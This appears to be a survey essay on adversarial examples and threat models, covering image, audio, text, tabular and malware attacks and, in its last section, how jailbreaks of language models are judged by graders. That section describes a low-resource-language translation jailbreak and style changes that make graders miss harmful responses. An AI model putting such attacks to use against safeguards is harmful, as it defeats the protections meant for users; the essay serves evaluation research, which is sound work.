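Each λ is the variance of the samples along one of D perpendicular directions. If the variances are 1, 1 and 0, the ratio is 2. If they are 1, 0.1 and 0.1, it is about 1.4, because nearly all the variation lies along one direction. A second estimate compares each sample's distances to its nearest and second-nearest neighbours, and gives only a lower bound for the networks. On CIFAR-10, where D is 3,072, the results were roughly as follows:

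| Pictures | Participation ratio | Nearest-neighbour estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Photographs of one class | 10 | 20 |
| Standard network's set | 3,060 | At least 500 |
| Most robust networks' sets | 250 | At least 150 |

At a higher resolution, with 150,528 values, CLIP had a ratio above 135,000 for "a photo of a bedroom" and about the same for a string of random letters.

Salvatore and colleagues argue that these dimensions explain adversarial examples. A set that extends in nearly every direction passes close to every picture, so a small change can move any picture into it. In a simplified model with a D-dimensional input space, the expected squared distance from a random point to a wide, d-dimensional set is about (D − d)/6, which is 509 when d is 20 and 2 when d is 3,060. Limiting the set's width adds a term that raises the second figure, and in their simulation the squared distance fell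 from about 500 to about 50. As predicted, among 18 CIFAR-10 networks, those with lower-dimensional sets tended to have higher robust accuracy and sets farther from random noise.

The comparison with people is less secure, because the figures of 10 and 20 come from photographs alone. People still call a photograph of a cat a cat when faint noise is added. That noise can vary independently in all 3,072 values, so the set of images people call cats strictly has 3,072 dimensions, as the standard network's does. Including noisy images would leave the participation ratio near 10, because random noise of up to 8/255 adds less than 1% to the variance of typical CIFAR-10 photographs.

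Larger changes that people disregard would raise the participation ratio much more. Suppose every picture has the same cat in the left half and different random static in the right half. People would call all of these pictures cats, provided the cat is clear enough to recognise. But the 1,536 values in the right half would vary independently and by the same amount, so the participation ratio would be 1,536, about six times the figure for the most robust networks. Ordinary photographs cover only a small part of what people would accept as a cat.

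The sampling methods differ as well. The network's samples started as noise and stopped changing once the network was confident, so they kept much of the noise, which has a ratio close to 3,072. A fair human estimate would require starting from the same noise and changing it until people confidently saw a cat. The figures of 3,060 and 10 therefore compare generated pictures with photographs, and the gap between the human and machine sets could be much smaller.

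The network's samples are more direct evidence that the sets differ. Most look like static, and no one would confidently call them cats or trucks. Only some classes in the most robust networks produced recognisable pictures. In a network with 71.07% robust accuracy, these included a horse, a dog and a deer, from sets with participation ratios between 80 and 140. A network with 43.21% robust accuracy still produced only noise, with ratios from about 1,400 to 3,000, so a network can become considerably more robust while its set remains mostly unrecognisable.

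The correlation across the 18 networks does not depend on the human figure, but the 0.9 threshold may exaggerate it. Robust networks usually give about 60% to 70% probability to photographs they classify correctly, whereas standard networks often give at least 95%. A typical cat photograph therefore falls outside a robust network's set but inside a standard network's. Some of the fall in dimension could reflect lower confidence rather than closer agreement with people. Setting the threshold according to each network's usual confidence would help separate these two explanations.

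### Images that split robust networks

Comparing people and networks on the same images avoids having to estimate the whole human set. *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, by Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, does this with 1,008 images on which pairs of robust classifiers disagree. A search produced each image by adjusting the inputs of BigGAN, an image generator, until the two classifiers confidently chose different classes. The eight classes included lions, race cars and container ships, and ten participants judged each image.

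The four classifiers each agreed with people about half the time. The design guaranteed an average of 50%, so the finding is that no classifier stood out, although the design allowed one to. When Reznik and colleagues simulated human answers from one classifier's predictions, that classifier's agreement rate reached 85.5% to 87.9%, which would have left the other three at about 38% on average. With real participants, the rates stayed between 45.3% and 54.5% even on images where all ten participants agreed.

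The 17 additional robust models provide stronger evidence, because their average was not constrained to be 50%. On average, they agreed with participants 67.3% of the time, about 17 points above the 50% expected from random guessing. Participants agreed with one another 81.3% of the time, about 31 points above chance. Even the best of the 17 models reached only 73.2%.

The size of that gap still depends on the images, and it would probably be smaller on ordinary photographs. These images came from a search for ones that divide robust ImageNet classifiers, and nobody ran a similar search for images that divide people. The 17 models are also robust ImageNet classifiers, so they may share some of the weaknesses the search exploited, although their training methods and data varied.

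Among the 17 models, higher accuracy under attack was not associated with closer agreement with people. With so few models, only a strong relationship would have been detectable, but the result is consistent with the metamer study. Adversarial training makes networks more like people in some respects, but among adversarially trained networks, a higher robustness score does not reliably indicate a more human-like network. One reason is that training at 4/255 constrains a network's answers only for images very close to its training images. The generated images lie outside those regions, but people still classify them consistently.

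### Correctness or likeness to people

Whether a network should share people's invariances depends on what determines the correct label. If the task is to name what people see in a picture, a correct network has to group pictures by label as people do, but it doesn't have to share their metamers, which are different pictures that look identical to people. It can detect the difference between two such pictures as long as it gives them the same label.

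If a scan's label comes from a biopsy, a pattern that people cannot see may be legitimate evidence for that label. Buckner asks whether people would use such patterns in their own categories if they could recognise them. For tumours they surely would, since doctors already use stains and scanners to show things they cannot otherwise see. Making the network ignore the pattern would then make it more like people but less accurate, just as ignoring the second number lowered accuracy from 98.7% to 84.1%. The reason to ignore it anyway is security, since an attacker might change the pattern, but that reason also applies to patterns people can see.

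Feather and colleagues want networks to resemble human perception because they are testing them as models of it. A network whose metamers people cannot recognise fails as a model even if it labels every photograph correctly. Salvatore and colleagues also want machine vision to work more like human vision, and they call accepting a network's reliance on invisible patterns "a concession". Human-like vision may be a worthwhile aim, but a network can label photographs correctly without it.

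In the experiment by Reznik and colleagues, the two requirements coincide. No real lion or race car was photographed to make the generated images, so the only available standard for them is what people see in them, and a classifier can be correct only by answering as people do.

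## Choosing a threat model when imperceptibility is optional

Researchers often study adversarial examples to improve security, so their threat models should describe plausible attackers. An attacker needs to hide a change only if someone might see it, object to it, and act in time.

### Five constraints on an attacker

*Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research* (Gilmer, Adams and colleagues, 2018) sorts attackers by the constraints on their inputs. An indistinguishable perturbation must look identical to an original that the attacker did not choose. A content-preserving perturbation may visibly change that original as long as it keeps the content, such as the person shown. A non-suspicious input needs no original but has to pass as real. A content-constrained input only has to carry some content, such as an advertisement or working malware, and an unconstrained input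 can be anything.

| Constraint | Realistic case | Who might notice |
|---|---|---|
| Indistinguishable | A ballot with an empty bubble that the scanner counts as filled | The voter |
| Content-preserving | An illegal stream of a boxing match that evades a copyright filter | The viewers, who want it to work |
| Non-suspicious | A banned person who gets past a face-recognition camera in disguise | Security guards |
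| Content-constrained | An advertisement sent as an image to evade a spam filter | The recipient, who is meant to read it |
| Unconstrained | A thief who unlocks a stolen phone that uses face recognition | Nobody |

Only the ballot requires a change that people cannot see. Boxing fans will accept a video that is cropped or has a wide border. The guards do not know every banned face, so the disguise has to look like a real person but does not have to look like the wearer.

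In 2018, Gilmer and colleagues found no compelling case for indistinguishable perturbations. Mahmood, Verma and colleagues (2025) describe a possible case in *Busting the Paper Ballot*, where an attacker has compromised the company that prints the ballots. Voters inspect the ballot as they fill it in, so every bubble has to look empty. If a voter skips a contest, the scanner may count a vote that nobody cast. The danger is hypothetical, because Mahmood and colleagues tested common types of classifier rather than the software in any real voting machine.

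In one ballot-scanning example, a candidate leads by 2 percentage points and 12% of voters skip the contest. The scanner's classifier has 90% robust accuracy, so it misreads a tenth of the altered bubbles. Some voters who chose the leader then appear to have voted twice, and 30% of them submit the ballot anyway, which cancels their vote. The other candidate ends up about half a point ahead. The threat model therefore also determines how much robust accuracy is enough.

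Even in this case, the altered ballot does not strictly have to be indistinguishable from a clean one. Voters can compare a bubble with the others on the page, but they have no clean copy of the ballot. A mark that they mistook for a printing flaw might serve the attacker as well as an invisible one.

Phishing pages, which imitate a company's website to steal passwords, have to get past both a detector and the person they target. In *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?*, Yuan, Hao and colleagues (2024) showed 470 people a mixture of real and phishing pages. Half of the participants saw ordinary phishing pages, and the other half saw pages altered to evade detectors. Three of the four laboratory alterations left the pages about as deceptive as ordinary phishing pages. The exception was added typos, which people noticed more than a replaced background, although replacing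 the background changes far more of the image. Pages from real criminals that had evaded a commercial detector were easier to spot than ordinary phishing pages. Participants knew the study was about phishing, so they were probably more alert than usual. The attacker needs people to believe the page, and the number of changed pixels is a poor guide to whether they will.

### Why few attackers are bound by a small norm

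Gilmer and colleagues found the same rules in well over fifty papers on defences. The attacker receives a random picture, may change it only within a norm limit, and wins if the classifier makes a mistake. For the crimes that these papers gave as motivation, Gilmer and colleagues usually found an easier method that ignored the limit. A driver who wants to avoid speeding fines gains little from a number plate that only a computer misreads, because a disputed fine goes to a human reviewer. Similarly, a bank clerk who looks at an altered cheque will see that the amount does not match the transaction.

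An attacker who can choose the picture may not need to alter it. The CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues misclassified 12.7% of clean pictures, so an attacker submitting them at random would need about eight attempts on average to find an error. The attacker would need about 19 against an ordinary network with 94.78% clean accuracy. Gilmer and colleagues call this the test set attack, and point out that a defence that lowers clean accuracy makes the attack easier.

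Goodfellow, who was one of the paper's authors, disagreed with his colleagues on this point. He argued that the total number of errors matters less for security than whether attackers can find them easily, repeat them, and use them against other models. The right trade-off depends on how often attackers are present. Suppose a defence costs *a* percentage points of accuracy without an attacker and gains *b* points with one. It improves average accuracy if attackers supply more than a share

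a / (a + b)

of the inputs. For the two CIFAR-10 networks, *a* is about 7.5 and *b* about 45.8, so the defence pays off if at least 14% of inputs come from attackers. This assumes that every error is equally costly and that the attackers stay within the norm limit. If they don't, the gain could be much smaller.

Later work mostly supports the view that real attackers use simpler methods. Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2022), in *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, cite abundant evidence that attackers use simple tactics against machine-learning systems. *A No-Defense Defense Against Gradient-Based Adversarial Attacks on ML-NIDS* (2026) repeats their observation that there is no concrete evidence of a real attacker using gradients to evade an intrusion detector. *You Don't Need Robust Machine Learning to Manage Adversarial Attack Risks* (2023) reviews attacks described as "real-world"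 and finds that some would not have achieved a real attacker's goals. Others were demonstrations by academics that criminals would have no obvious reason to repeat. This evidence concerns attacks that someone noticed and reported, so it could miss the most discreet ones.

### What the small-norm problem is good for

Defenders of the norm limit reply that it makes the problem precise. Carlini, Athalye and colleagues (2019), in *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness*, concede that the limit does not match real threats well. But they argue that a claim of robustness needs a stated limit, because otherwise nobody could refute it, or anyone could do so trivially by replacing the whole picture. Mangal, Leino and colleagues (2023), in *Is Certifying ℓp Robustness Still Worthwhile?*, add that a norm allows certified defences, which come with a mathematical proof that no change within the limit can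 alter the model's answer for a given input. They doubt that anyone could define similarity of meaning precisely enough for such a proof. A second network could judge similarity instead, but an attacker might fool both networks at once.

Precision is a good reason to study the problem, but it does not make the results relevant to security. According to Gilmer and colleagues, the norm limit began as a toy problem whose solution was supposed to carry over to harder ones, but the best defences trained directly for the limit and did not carry over. The MNIST defence of Mądry and colleagues had 0% accuracy when Gilmer and colleagues tested it with obvious changes to the background that left the digit readable. *Position* (2025), a paper on certified defences, argues that research on certificates is not aligned with security and may even harm it. The proofs are still valuable because, for attackers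 who respect the limit, they end the cycle in which new attacks break defences that had seemed to work.

Another reply is that robustness to small-norm perturbations is a minimum requirement. Croce and colleagues call it necessary but not sufficient, and Carlini and colleagues think a model without it will almost certainly fail against more realistic attackers too. This argument is convincing when the attacker uploads an image file and so controls every pixel. An upload filter that misses a banned picture after an invisible change has failed, even if most people who try to evade it use cruder methods.

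The argument that small-norm robustness is a minimum requirement is less convincing when a camera or scanner stands between the attacker and the classifier. Mangal and colleagues acknowledge the objection that the norm model then gives the attacker too much power, because it assumes complete control over the input. In the ballot study, printing and scanning greatly weakened the attacks. Nearly all of the imperceptible ones still worked against the most vulnerable classifier, but none worked against the most resilient ones. A classifier could therefore fail the digital test and still be safe from an attacker who can only print. Grosse, Bieringer and colleagues also note in *Towards More Practical Threat Models in Artificial Intelligence Security* that researchers often study models in isolation, although in practice models are parts of larger systems, which may have other safeguards. Small-norm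 robustness is therefore a minimum requirement only for some systems.

The most persuasive reply holds even without an attacker. Mangal and colleagues imagine a classifier that calls a cat a dog because the picture contains a tennis ball, which may predict dogs in the training data but doesn't make an animal a dog. They argue that a classifier whose answer changes because of a meaningless perturbation has likewise learned an unsuitable concept. Carlini and colleagues similarly use adversarial robustness to measure the gap between human and machine decision-making. They also point out that an attack can expose rare failures. If a system fails once in a billion random trials, a million trials have only about a 0.1% chance of revealing the failure.

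Gilmer and colleagues accept this kind of motivation and recommend presenting such work as a contribution to machine learning instead of security. A small change is useful for this purpose because it nearly guarantees that the correct label stays the same, whether or not an attacker would need to keep the change small. But failing the test is more informative than passing it. Tramèr and colleagues found robust digit classifiers that kept the old label for altered images in which people saw a different digit, so passing does not show that a model has learned the right concept. Calling the perturbation meaningless also takes human perception as the standard.

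### Images with no original

If attackers can create inputs from scratch, a test should let them do so. An unrestricted adversarial example is an input that fools a model and need not stay within a norm bound around an original. In the broadest version there is no original whose label can be copied, so people have to label the image and, if the threat model requires it, confirm that it looks plausible.

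Brown, Carlini and colleagues (2018), in *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples*, proposed a contest in which models had to tell birds from bicycles and attackers could submit any image. An attack succeeded if every human judge agreed that the image clearly showed one of the two and the model confidently chose the other. Models could decline to answer, but not on more than 20% of a set of clean pictures. A defence that survived for 90 days would win half of the prize money. The judges assessed whether the label was clear, not whether the image was plausible, so an odd-looking bird was acceptable if it was unmistakably a bird. To allow for mistakes by the judges, defenders could appeal verdicts they disagreed with.

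*Constructing Unrestricted Adversarial Examples with Generative Models* (2018) describes an attack that uses an image generator to make pictures from scratch. Online workers labelled the pictures and, in a separate test, tried to tell them from real ones shown alongside. The attack succeeded more often against certified MNIST classifiers than any attack within the certified limit of 0.1 could. The certificates were still correct, because they did not cover these pictures.

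People can agree about a label and still doubt that a picture is real. In *Fine-grained Synthesis of Unrestricted Adversarial Examples* (2019), three workers labelled each of 4,800 generated pictures, and the majority gave the intended label 99.2% of the time. Workers judged 70.8% to 74.3% of the adversarial pictures to be real, compared with 74.7% of pictures from the same generator without an attack. The attack made the pictures only slightly less convincing, but the comparison was with other generated pictures, not with photographs. *Adaptive Generation of Unrestricted Adversarial Inputs* (2019) set a stricter standard, under which a set of images is realistic only if people cannot reliably distinguish it from the original dataset.

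### Testing attacks advertised as unnoticeable

Many later attacks do start from a photograph but change it without a norm limit, for example by recolouring a wall. Their developers often describe the changes as imperceptible. Fazlija, Zühlke and colleagues (2025), in *SCOOTER*, set up a protocol for checking such descriptions. They require that people's most common label stay the same, that the model give a different label, and that

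| average rating of altered images − average rating of real images | ≤ Δ.

The ratings run from −2 ("definitely modified") to +2 ("definitely real"). Fazlija and colleagues set Δ at 0.2, based on how much the average rating for real photographs varied between simulated groups of participants. People rate each image without the original beside it, so the ratings test whether an image is non-suspicious rather than indistinguishable.

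Participants first took a test for colour blindness and had to pick out the altered picture in at least five of six pairs. Each person then rated 50 real photographs and 50 altered by a single attack. They also saw six attention checks, three with obvious, severe distortions and three with written instructions to choose a particular answer. Fazlija and colleagues excluded anyone who failed two or more of these checks, which left 346 participants and 34,600 ratings of images drawn from 2,966 real photographs and 6,924 altered ones.

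Fazlija and colleagues also used a suitable statistical test, an equivalence test, under which an attack counts as imperceptible only if there is good evidence that the difference between two averages is within 0.2. An ordinary test for a difference may find none simply because the study was too small.

All six attacks failed. Three of them recolour a photograph, and the others use diffusion models, a type of image generator:

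| Attack | Method | Fooled the classifier | Altered images | Real images | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticAdv | Recolouring | 14.2% | −1.06 | 0.92 | 1.98 |
| cAdv | Recolouring | 30.8% | −1.67 | 0.92 | 2.59 |
| Natural Color Fool | Recolouring | 92.2% | −1.69 | 1.03 | 2.72 |
| DiffAttack | Diffusion | 45.2% | −1.39 | 1.00 | 2.39 |
| AdvPP | Diffusion | 8.1% | −0.52 | 0.59 | 1.11 |
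| ACA | Diffusion | 42.8% | −1.16 | 0.72 | 1.87 |

Even the least noticeable attack, AdvPP, missed the limit by a factor of more than five, and it rarely fooled the classifier. Natural Color Fool nearly always fooled the classifier, but people spotted its changes most easily. AdvPP also seems to have made participants doubt the real photographs, which they rated lower than participants in the other studies did.

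Automated checks were unreliable substitutes for people. A combined score from eight standard measures of image quality ranked Natural Color Fool first. GPT-4o recognised 95.8% of the real photographs as real but flagged only 29.5% of the AdvPP images.

The result is strong evidence against calling these attacks imperceptible, at least under the study's conditions. Participants had just practised finding altered pictures and knew to look for more. The classifier was adversarially trained, so the attacks may have needed larger changes than they would against an ordinary one. Participants rated how real the images looked but did not name the objects in them, so the study did not test whether the labels stayed the same. ACA in particular produced new pictures that only vaguely resembled the originals. An attack that fails this test could still be dangerous where nobody is looking for alterations.

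### A road-sign camera with and without a driver

Recent threat models differ in how they limit the attacker. *Auditing Adversarial Robustness with Training-time Canaries*, from November 2026, uses the model it calls "established", in which the attacker knows everything about the classifier and its defence but may only add a perturbation within a norm limit. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of AI systems that act in the physical world, instead distinguishes attackers by their access, knowledge of the model, persistence and physical proximity. It warns that success rates are not comparable across threat models. When a person supervises a system that reads images, the threat model also has to include what that person would notice and do.

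Suppose a car with nobody on board relies on a camera to read a stop sign, and an attacker can reach the sign but not the camera's pixels. The attack doesn't have to go unnoticed by any person, so the human condition is "none". Gilmer and colleagues point out that the attacker could put a bag over the sign or knock it down, which takes no knowledge of machine learning and works in any light and from any angle. Carlini and colleagues doubt that many real attackers would have a financial motive to harm self-driving cars, but a sign can also go missing without an attacker, for example when the wind knocks it over.

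If a stop sign is lying face down, "no stop sign" is an accurate description of the camera image, but the car still has to stop. The correct answer depends on the rule at the junction, just as the correct label for an altered medical scan depends on the patient's actual condition. A better classifier cannot detect a sign that is no longer visible, so the car needs another safeguard, such as using a map or approaching junctions cautiously.

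One objection is that someone passing by might report a damaged sign. *Is current research on adversarial robustness addressing the right problem?* replies that people cannot always be there to check what a system sees, and that an attacker can wait until nobody is watching. The attacker doesn't need a subtle change, though one might last longer before anyone repairs the sign.

If the same car has a supervising driver with a brake pedal, the human condition becomes that the driver would not be alarmed in time to intervene. The driver never sees the clean sign beside the altered one and has little time to look. At 50 km/h the car covers about 14 metres per second, so a sign that becomes readable at 70 metres leaves about five seconds. Stickers or scratches might be plainly visible and still cause no concern, because many signs have them.

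An invisible change to a stop sign can be worse for the attacker than a large one, even though the strictest definition of an adversarial example allows only invisible changes. If the change is invisible, an attentive driver sees a normal stop sign and a car that is not slowing down, and so has a clear reason to brake. If the attacker has removed the sign, the driver may not know that the car should stop.

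A test of the supervised car would have to measure how often drivers brake in time, perhaps in a simulator, with changes to the sign that range from invisible alterations to its complete removal. The results would depend on the car's speed and how attentive the drivers were, which a norm limit can't represent. A test of the car with nobody on board would include the same changes but measure only whether the car stopped.

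## Sound, text, tables and software

Image researchers can show people two pictures and ask whether they look the same. This test needs changes for sound and text, and it would reveal little about a loan application or a computer program. Researchers in these fields have had to decide what should replace the requirement that a change be invisible, and what makes a model's answer wrong.

### Noise hidden under louder sounds

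An attack on a speech recogniser adds noise to a recording so that the program transcribes it as a sentence the attacker chose. Early attacks limited the noise with the L-infinity norm, but people could usually hear it. A better limit can be based on research on hearing. In a quiet room, people cannot hear a sound below a certain level, which depends on its frequency. A louder sound raises that level for sounds at nearby frequencies, an effect called masking. *Dompteur* (2021) gives the example of a loud 1 kHz tone that hides quieter tones close to it in frequency. Masking also continues briefly after the loud sound stops, because the ear needs time to recover.

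Qin, Carlini and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible, Robust, and Targeted Adversarial Examples for Automatic Speech Recognition*, turned masking between frequencies into a limit for attacks:

1. Cut the recording into overlapping windows of about an eighth of a second and measure the level at each frequency, in decibels.
2. Find the maskers, which are peaks that people could hear in a quiet room and that are louder than anything close to them in frequency.
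3. Estimate the level below which each masker hides other sounds, and combine these estimates with the hearing threshold in quiet. This gives a masking threshold θₓ(k) for every frequency k.
4. Penalise the perturbation δ wherever its level p_δ(k) exceeds that threshold, by the average over k of max(p_δ(k) − θₓ(k), 0).

If the threshold at some frequency is 40 decibels, noise at 35 adds nothing to the penalty and noise at 43 adds 3 before averaging. Unlike an Lp limit, the threshold depends on the recording, so loud speech allows a large change and a pause allows hardly any. The recogniser transcribed all 1,000 altered test clips as exactly the attacker's sentence, although it transcribed only 58.6% of the unaltered clips without a mistake.

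Qin and colleagues then recruited 80 people online, dropped three who failed simple checks, and gave each person one of three listening tasks:

| Task | Unaltered clips | Masked attack | Earlier L-infinity attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heard noise in a single clip | 19% | 23% | 66% |
| Picked the unaltered clip from a pair | 50% expected by chance | 66% | 82% |
| Called a pair identical | 85% | 76% | 24% |

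On its own, a masked clip sounded about as clean as an unaltered one. But listeners who could compare the two were right 66% of the time, which is better than chance. If they guessed whenever they heard no difference, they heard one in about a third of the pairs.

*An Integrated Algorithm for Robust and Imperceptible Audio Adversarial Examples* (2023), a smaller study, reported less favourable results. Its 25 listeners rated 82% of the original clips as clean, but only 36% of those with a masked perturbation. Perturbations are also harder to hide when the attack must still work when the clip is played aloud. Qin and colleagues designed clips to work despite simulated room echo. The attack succeeded about half the time, and people heard noise in 83% of the clips, compared with 6% of the unaltered ones.

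The test clips came from audiobooks, so the correct transcript of the original is the text the narrator read aloud, even if a listener mishears it. Listeners are needed only to confirm that the altered clip still carries the same words. In *Adversarial Attacks Against Automatic Speech Recognition Systems via Psychoacoustic Hiding* (2018), listeners wrote down what they heard and recognised none of the attacker's words, only the original ones.

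### Words that readers can always see

Text cannot be changed as faintly as the pixels of an image. The smallest possible edit replaces, adds or removes one character, and a reader who compares the two versions can see it, unless the characters look the same on screen, as the Latin and Cyrillic letter "a" do. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland and colleagues, 2020) therefore replaces invisibility with four conditions that an attack may have to meet, depending on its purpose. The altered text should keep the meaning, introduce no grammatical errors, stay close to the original in its characters, and not look tampered with.

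An edit that preserves a text's meaning usually preserves its correct label, but not always. Morris and colleagues give the example of a program that classifies passages as Modern or Early Modern English. Replacing "why" with "wherefore" keeps the meaning but changes the correct label.

Two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack, swap words for supposed synonyms until a classifier changes its answer. People rated whether the changes preserved the meaning, from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). The averages were 3.28 for TextFooler and 2.70 for GeneticAttack, both below the 4 that would mean "agree". In a separate test with film reviews, people told real sentences from TextFooler's with 69.2% accuracy, where guessing would give 50%. One attack turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". The classifier changed its answer from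 positive to negative, and most readers would probably agree with the new answer.

Morris and colleagues then tightened TextFooler's automatic limits on similarity until people on average agreed, or very nearly agreed, that the meaning was unchanged, and added a grammar checker. Across five datasets, the attack's success rate fell from 85–95% to 5–15%. The stricter limits probably also blocked some changes that readers would have accepted, so the true rate for valid attacks could be higher. But most of the apparent vulnerability depended on counting changes that people did not accept as synonyms. The original limits had also distorted the comparison with GeneticAttack. TextFooler had the higher reported success rate, but GeneticAttack's search method did better under identical limits.

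A larger study covered nine attacks that replace words. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, showed 378 people film and business reviews of up to 50 words and asked whether each was positive or negative, and whether a person had written it or a computer had altered it:

| Readers' answers | Original texts | Altered texts |
|---|---|---|
| Gave a different label from the dataset's | 11.22% | 28.14% |
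| Thought a computer had altered the text | 21.43% | 60.33% |

Readers thus rejected the label of more than a quarter of the altered texts, all of which would normally count as successful attacks. Some of these rejections were ordinary mistakes or disagreements, since readers also rejected the dataset's label for about 11% of the unaltered texts. The remaining difference, about 17 percentage points, varied greatly between attacks. For two of the nine attacks, readers gave the original label only 55.4% of the time, little better than a coin flip, while for four others the results did not differ significantly from those for unaltered text.

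Replacing more words made texts more suspicious to readers, but the number of replaced words did not predict whether readers still gave them the original label. A limit on the number of changed words therefore has the same weakness as an Lp norm, since changing one word can reverse a review's meaning even when changing ten others would not.

Many of the replacements are not synonyms. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (Chiang, 2022) found that four common methods produce many words that are ungrammatical or change the meaning, partly because a dictionary of synonyms lists words for every sense of the original. Other methods use a language model to find words that fit the gap. *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (2021) points out that a word can fit the context without preserving the meaning. For example,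 "superb" and "dreadful" both fit "The acting was ___".

Review datasets generally take their labels from the reviewers' own ratings, so a reader can misjudge the label of an original review. No reviewer has rated an altered version, so only readers can judge whether the old label still applies, as with an altered photograph.

### What a loan officer would check

A table of data may contain a loan applicant's income, age and number of pets. Most people cannot tell at a glance whether such a record deserves a loan or whether someone has falsified it. Ballet, Renard and colleagues (2019), in *Imperceptible Adversarial Attacks on Tabular Data*, propose that a change is imperceptible if it affects only columns that an expert would be unlikely to check. They measure it with a weighted norm:

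perceptibility = ‖v ⊙ r‖ₚ.

Here r lists the change in each column, v lists how much attention an expert gives each column, and ⊙ again multiplies entry by entry. Suppose income has a weight of 0.9 and the number of pets has a weight of 0.1. After rescaling the columns, raising income by one unit counts as 0.9 and raising the number of pets by three units counts as 0.3, so the larger change is less perceptible.

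Their attack succeeded about 95% of the time on three of four financial datasets and 86% on the fourth. Its changes were on average 1.7 times as large as those of DeepFool, an attack designed for images, but smaller by the weighted measure.

However, no expert took part. Ballet and colleagues set each column's weight from its correlation with the outcome, as a simple imitation of an expert's intuition. A real loan officer might check a column because it is easy to verify, or because applicants often lie about it. The attack also keeps each value within the range found in the data, but it checks each column separately, so it could allow a 20-year-old with 30 years of work experience, which any loan officer would notice.

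The expert's attention only determines which changes an attacker can make unnoticed. The correct decision depends on whether the applicant will repay, which a false entry about pets does not affect. The original label therefore stays correct, just as a patient with an edited scan still has a tumour. A loan officer who finds the form convincing can still be wrong to approve the application.

### Programs that still do what they did

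Malware has the clearest objective standard. A program that steals passwords is malicious whatever anyone thinks of its file. Henderson and colleagues assume that disguising the program cannot change this, which is true only if the program still works afterwards. *DMLDroid* (2025) points out that changing a pixel leaves the object in a picture intact, whereas a small change to a program can easily break it. A broken program that gets past a detector may no longer be harmful, so it has not fooled the detector in any useful sense.

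Attack researchers therefore have to show that the program's behaviour has survived. Pierazzi, Pendlebury and colleagues (2019), in *Intriguing Properties of Adversarial ML Attacks in the Problem Space*, note that no general procedure can decide whether two programs are equivalent. They define equivalence relative to a set of tests instead. The original z and the altered version z′ count as equivalent if they give the same result on every test τ in the set:

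⟦z⟧^τ = ⟦z′⟧^τ for all τ.

The reliability of this standard depends on the tests used. According to *DroidBreaker* (Scano, Soi and colleagues, 2026), earlier studies of Android apps mostly checked that an altered app could be installed and started, and so overestimated how often attacks succeed. More thorough checks compare what the original and altered apps do while running. In *DMLDroid*, over 95% of altered apps kept their malicious behaviour. *Tarallo* (2025) ran both versions of each program five times in an isolated environment and found that 89% kept their function. Some of the differences in *Tarallo* may be due to chance, since a program does not always behave the same way each time it runs.

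These checks can be incomplete, but none relies on how the file looks to people, so all three premises of the circular argument are missing. If a human analyst and a detector both classify a working program that steals passwords as harmless, both are wrong. Pierazzi and colleagues include plausibility to a human inspector, but as a separate condition that matters when someone examines the program.

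People still decide which behaviour counts as malicious. A program that lets someone control a computer remotely may be a support tool or spyware, depending on whether the owner agreed to it. But people base that decision on what the program does and to whom, and they can make it before anyone alters the file.

### Rules and graders for language models

For language models, the standard is entirely a decision about what counts as harmful. A jailbreak is an input that gets a model to produce something its safeguards are meant to prevent. It doesn't have to be a slightly changed version of an original input. Rando, Zhang and colleagues (2025) explain in *Position: Adversarial ML for LLMs Is Not Making Any Progress* that image researchers need to limit the change because the right answer depends on the picture, whereas a harmful response is supposed to be wrong whatever the user typed.

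Success therefore depends on a judgment of the output rather than on how people perceive the input. The developer's policy sets out what the model must not produce, but "harmful" has no formal definition, so each response has to be judged against the policy. Human raters are slow and expensive, so researchers mostly use a second language model as a grader, or a simple program that searches for refusal phrases. *AlcaTRAz* (2026) finds no universally adopted standard for success.

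The choice of grader can decide the result. Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026), in *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, tested eight attacks on three small, older models with 50 harmful requests each. One of their graders was a language model that followed a published scoring guide, StrongREJECT. It notes whether the response is a refusal (r = 1 or 0) and rates how specific (s) and convincing (c) it is, each from 1 to 5. The score is

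(1 − r)(s + c − 2) / 8,

and anything above 0.5 counts as a success. A response that is not a refusal, with ratings of 4 and 3, scores 0.625 and passes.

An attack that translated requests into languages such as Zulu and Scots Gaelic succeeded 96.0% of the time when any response without a refusal phrase counted as a success, but 2.7% of the time under the scoring guide. On one model, 31 of 50 selected responses had merely translated the request back into English, so the phrase search was plainly wrong about those. But Nguyen and colleagues warn that disagreement between graders does not generally show which one is wrong, and they had no human labels to determine this.

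Repeated attempts make a grader's mistakes more serious. Suppose a grader wrongly flags 1% of harmless responses, and an attack counts as successful if any of 90 responses is flagged. If the mistakes are independent, the attack has a 1 − 0.99⁹⁰, or about 60%, chance of being counted as successful even if the model never produces anything harmful. A model may also comply without any attack, so *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) measures how often responses break the rules with and without an attack.

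Studies that compare graders with people reach very different conclusions:

- In *Locating and Steering Refusal Beyond Attention* (2026), two people agreed on 89.0% of responses, and the main grader matched their consensus on 94.8% of 97 responses. All five of its errors were safe responses that it had counted as successful attacks.
- In *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025), three experts had an agreement rate of 95%. The best grader, GPT-4, reached 88%, and several others about 80%.
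- *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four graders with 6,642 human labels and found them only slightly better than chance.

The third study used much harder cases. It included only responses that another grader had flagged as harmful, which removed most of the plain refusals that any grader gets right. People judged 5,205 of the included responses to be harmless, and the study measured accuracy on sets with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses. If 900 of 1,000 responses are plain refusals, a grader that guesses on the other 100 still agrees with people about 95% of the time. High overall agreement can therefore hide poor judgement on the responses that determine whether an attack worked.

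Using several graders does not solve this, because in the same study they sometimes agreed almost unanimously but contradicted the human labels. Graders can also be attacked. *Know Thy Judge* (Eiras, Zemour and colleagues, 2025) found that a change in writing style alone could raise a grader's miss rate on harmful responses by up to 24 percentage points, and that deliberate attacks made some graders miss every harmful response.

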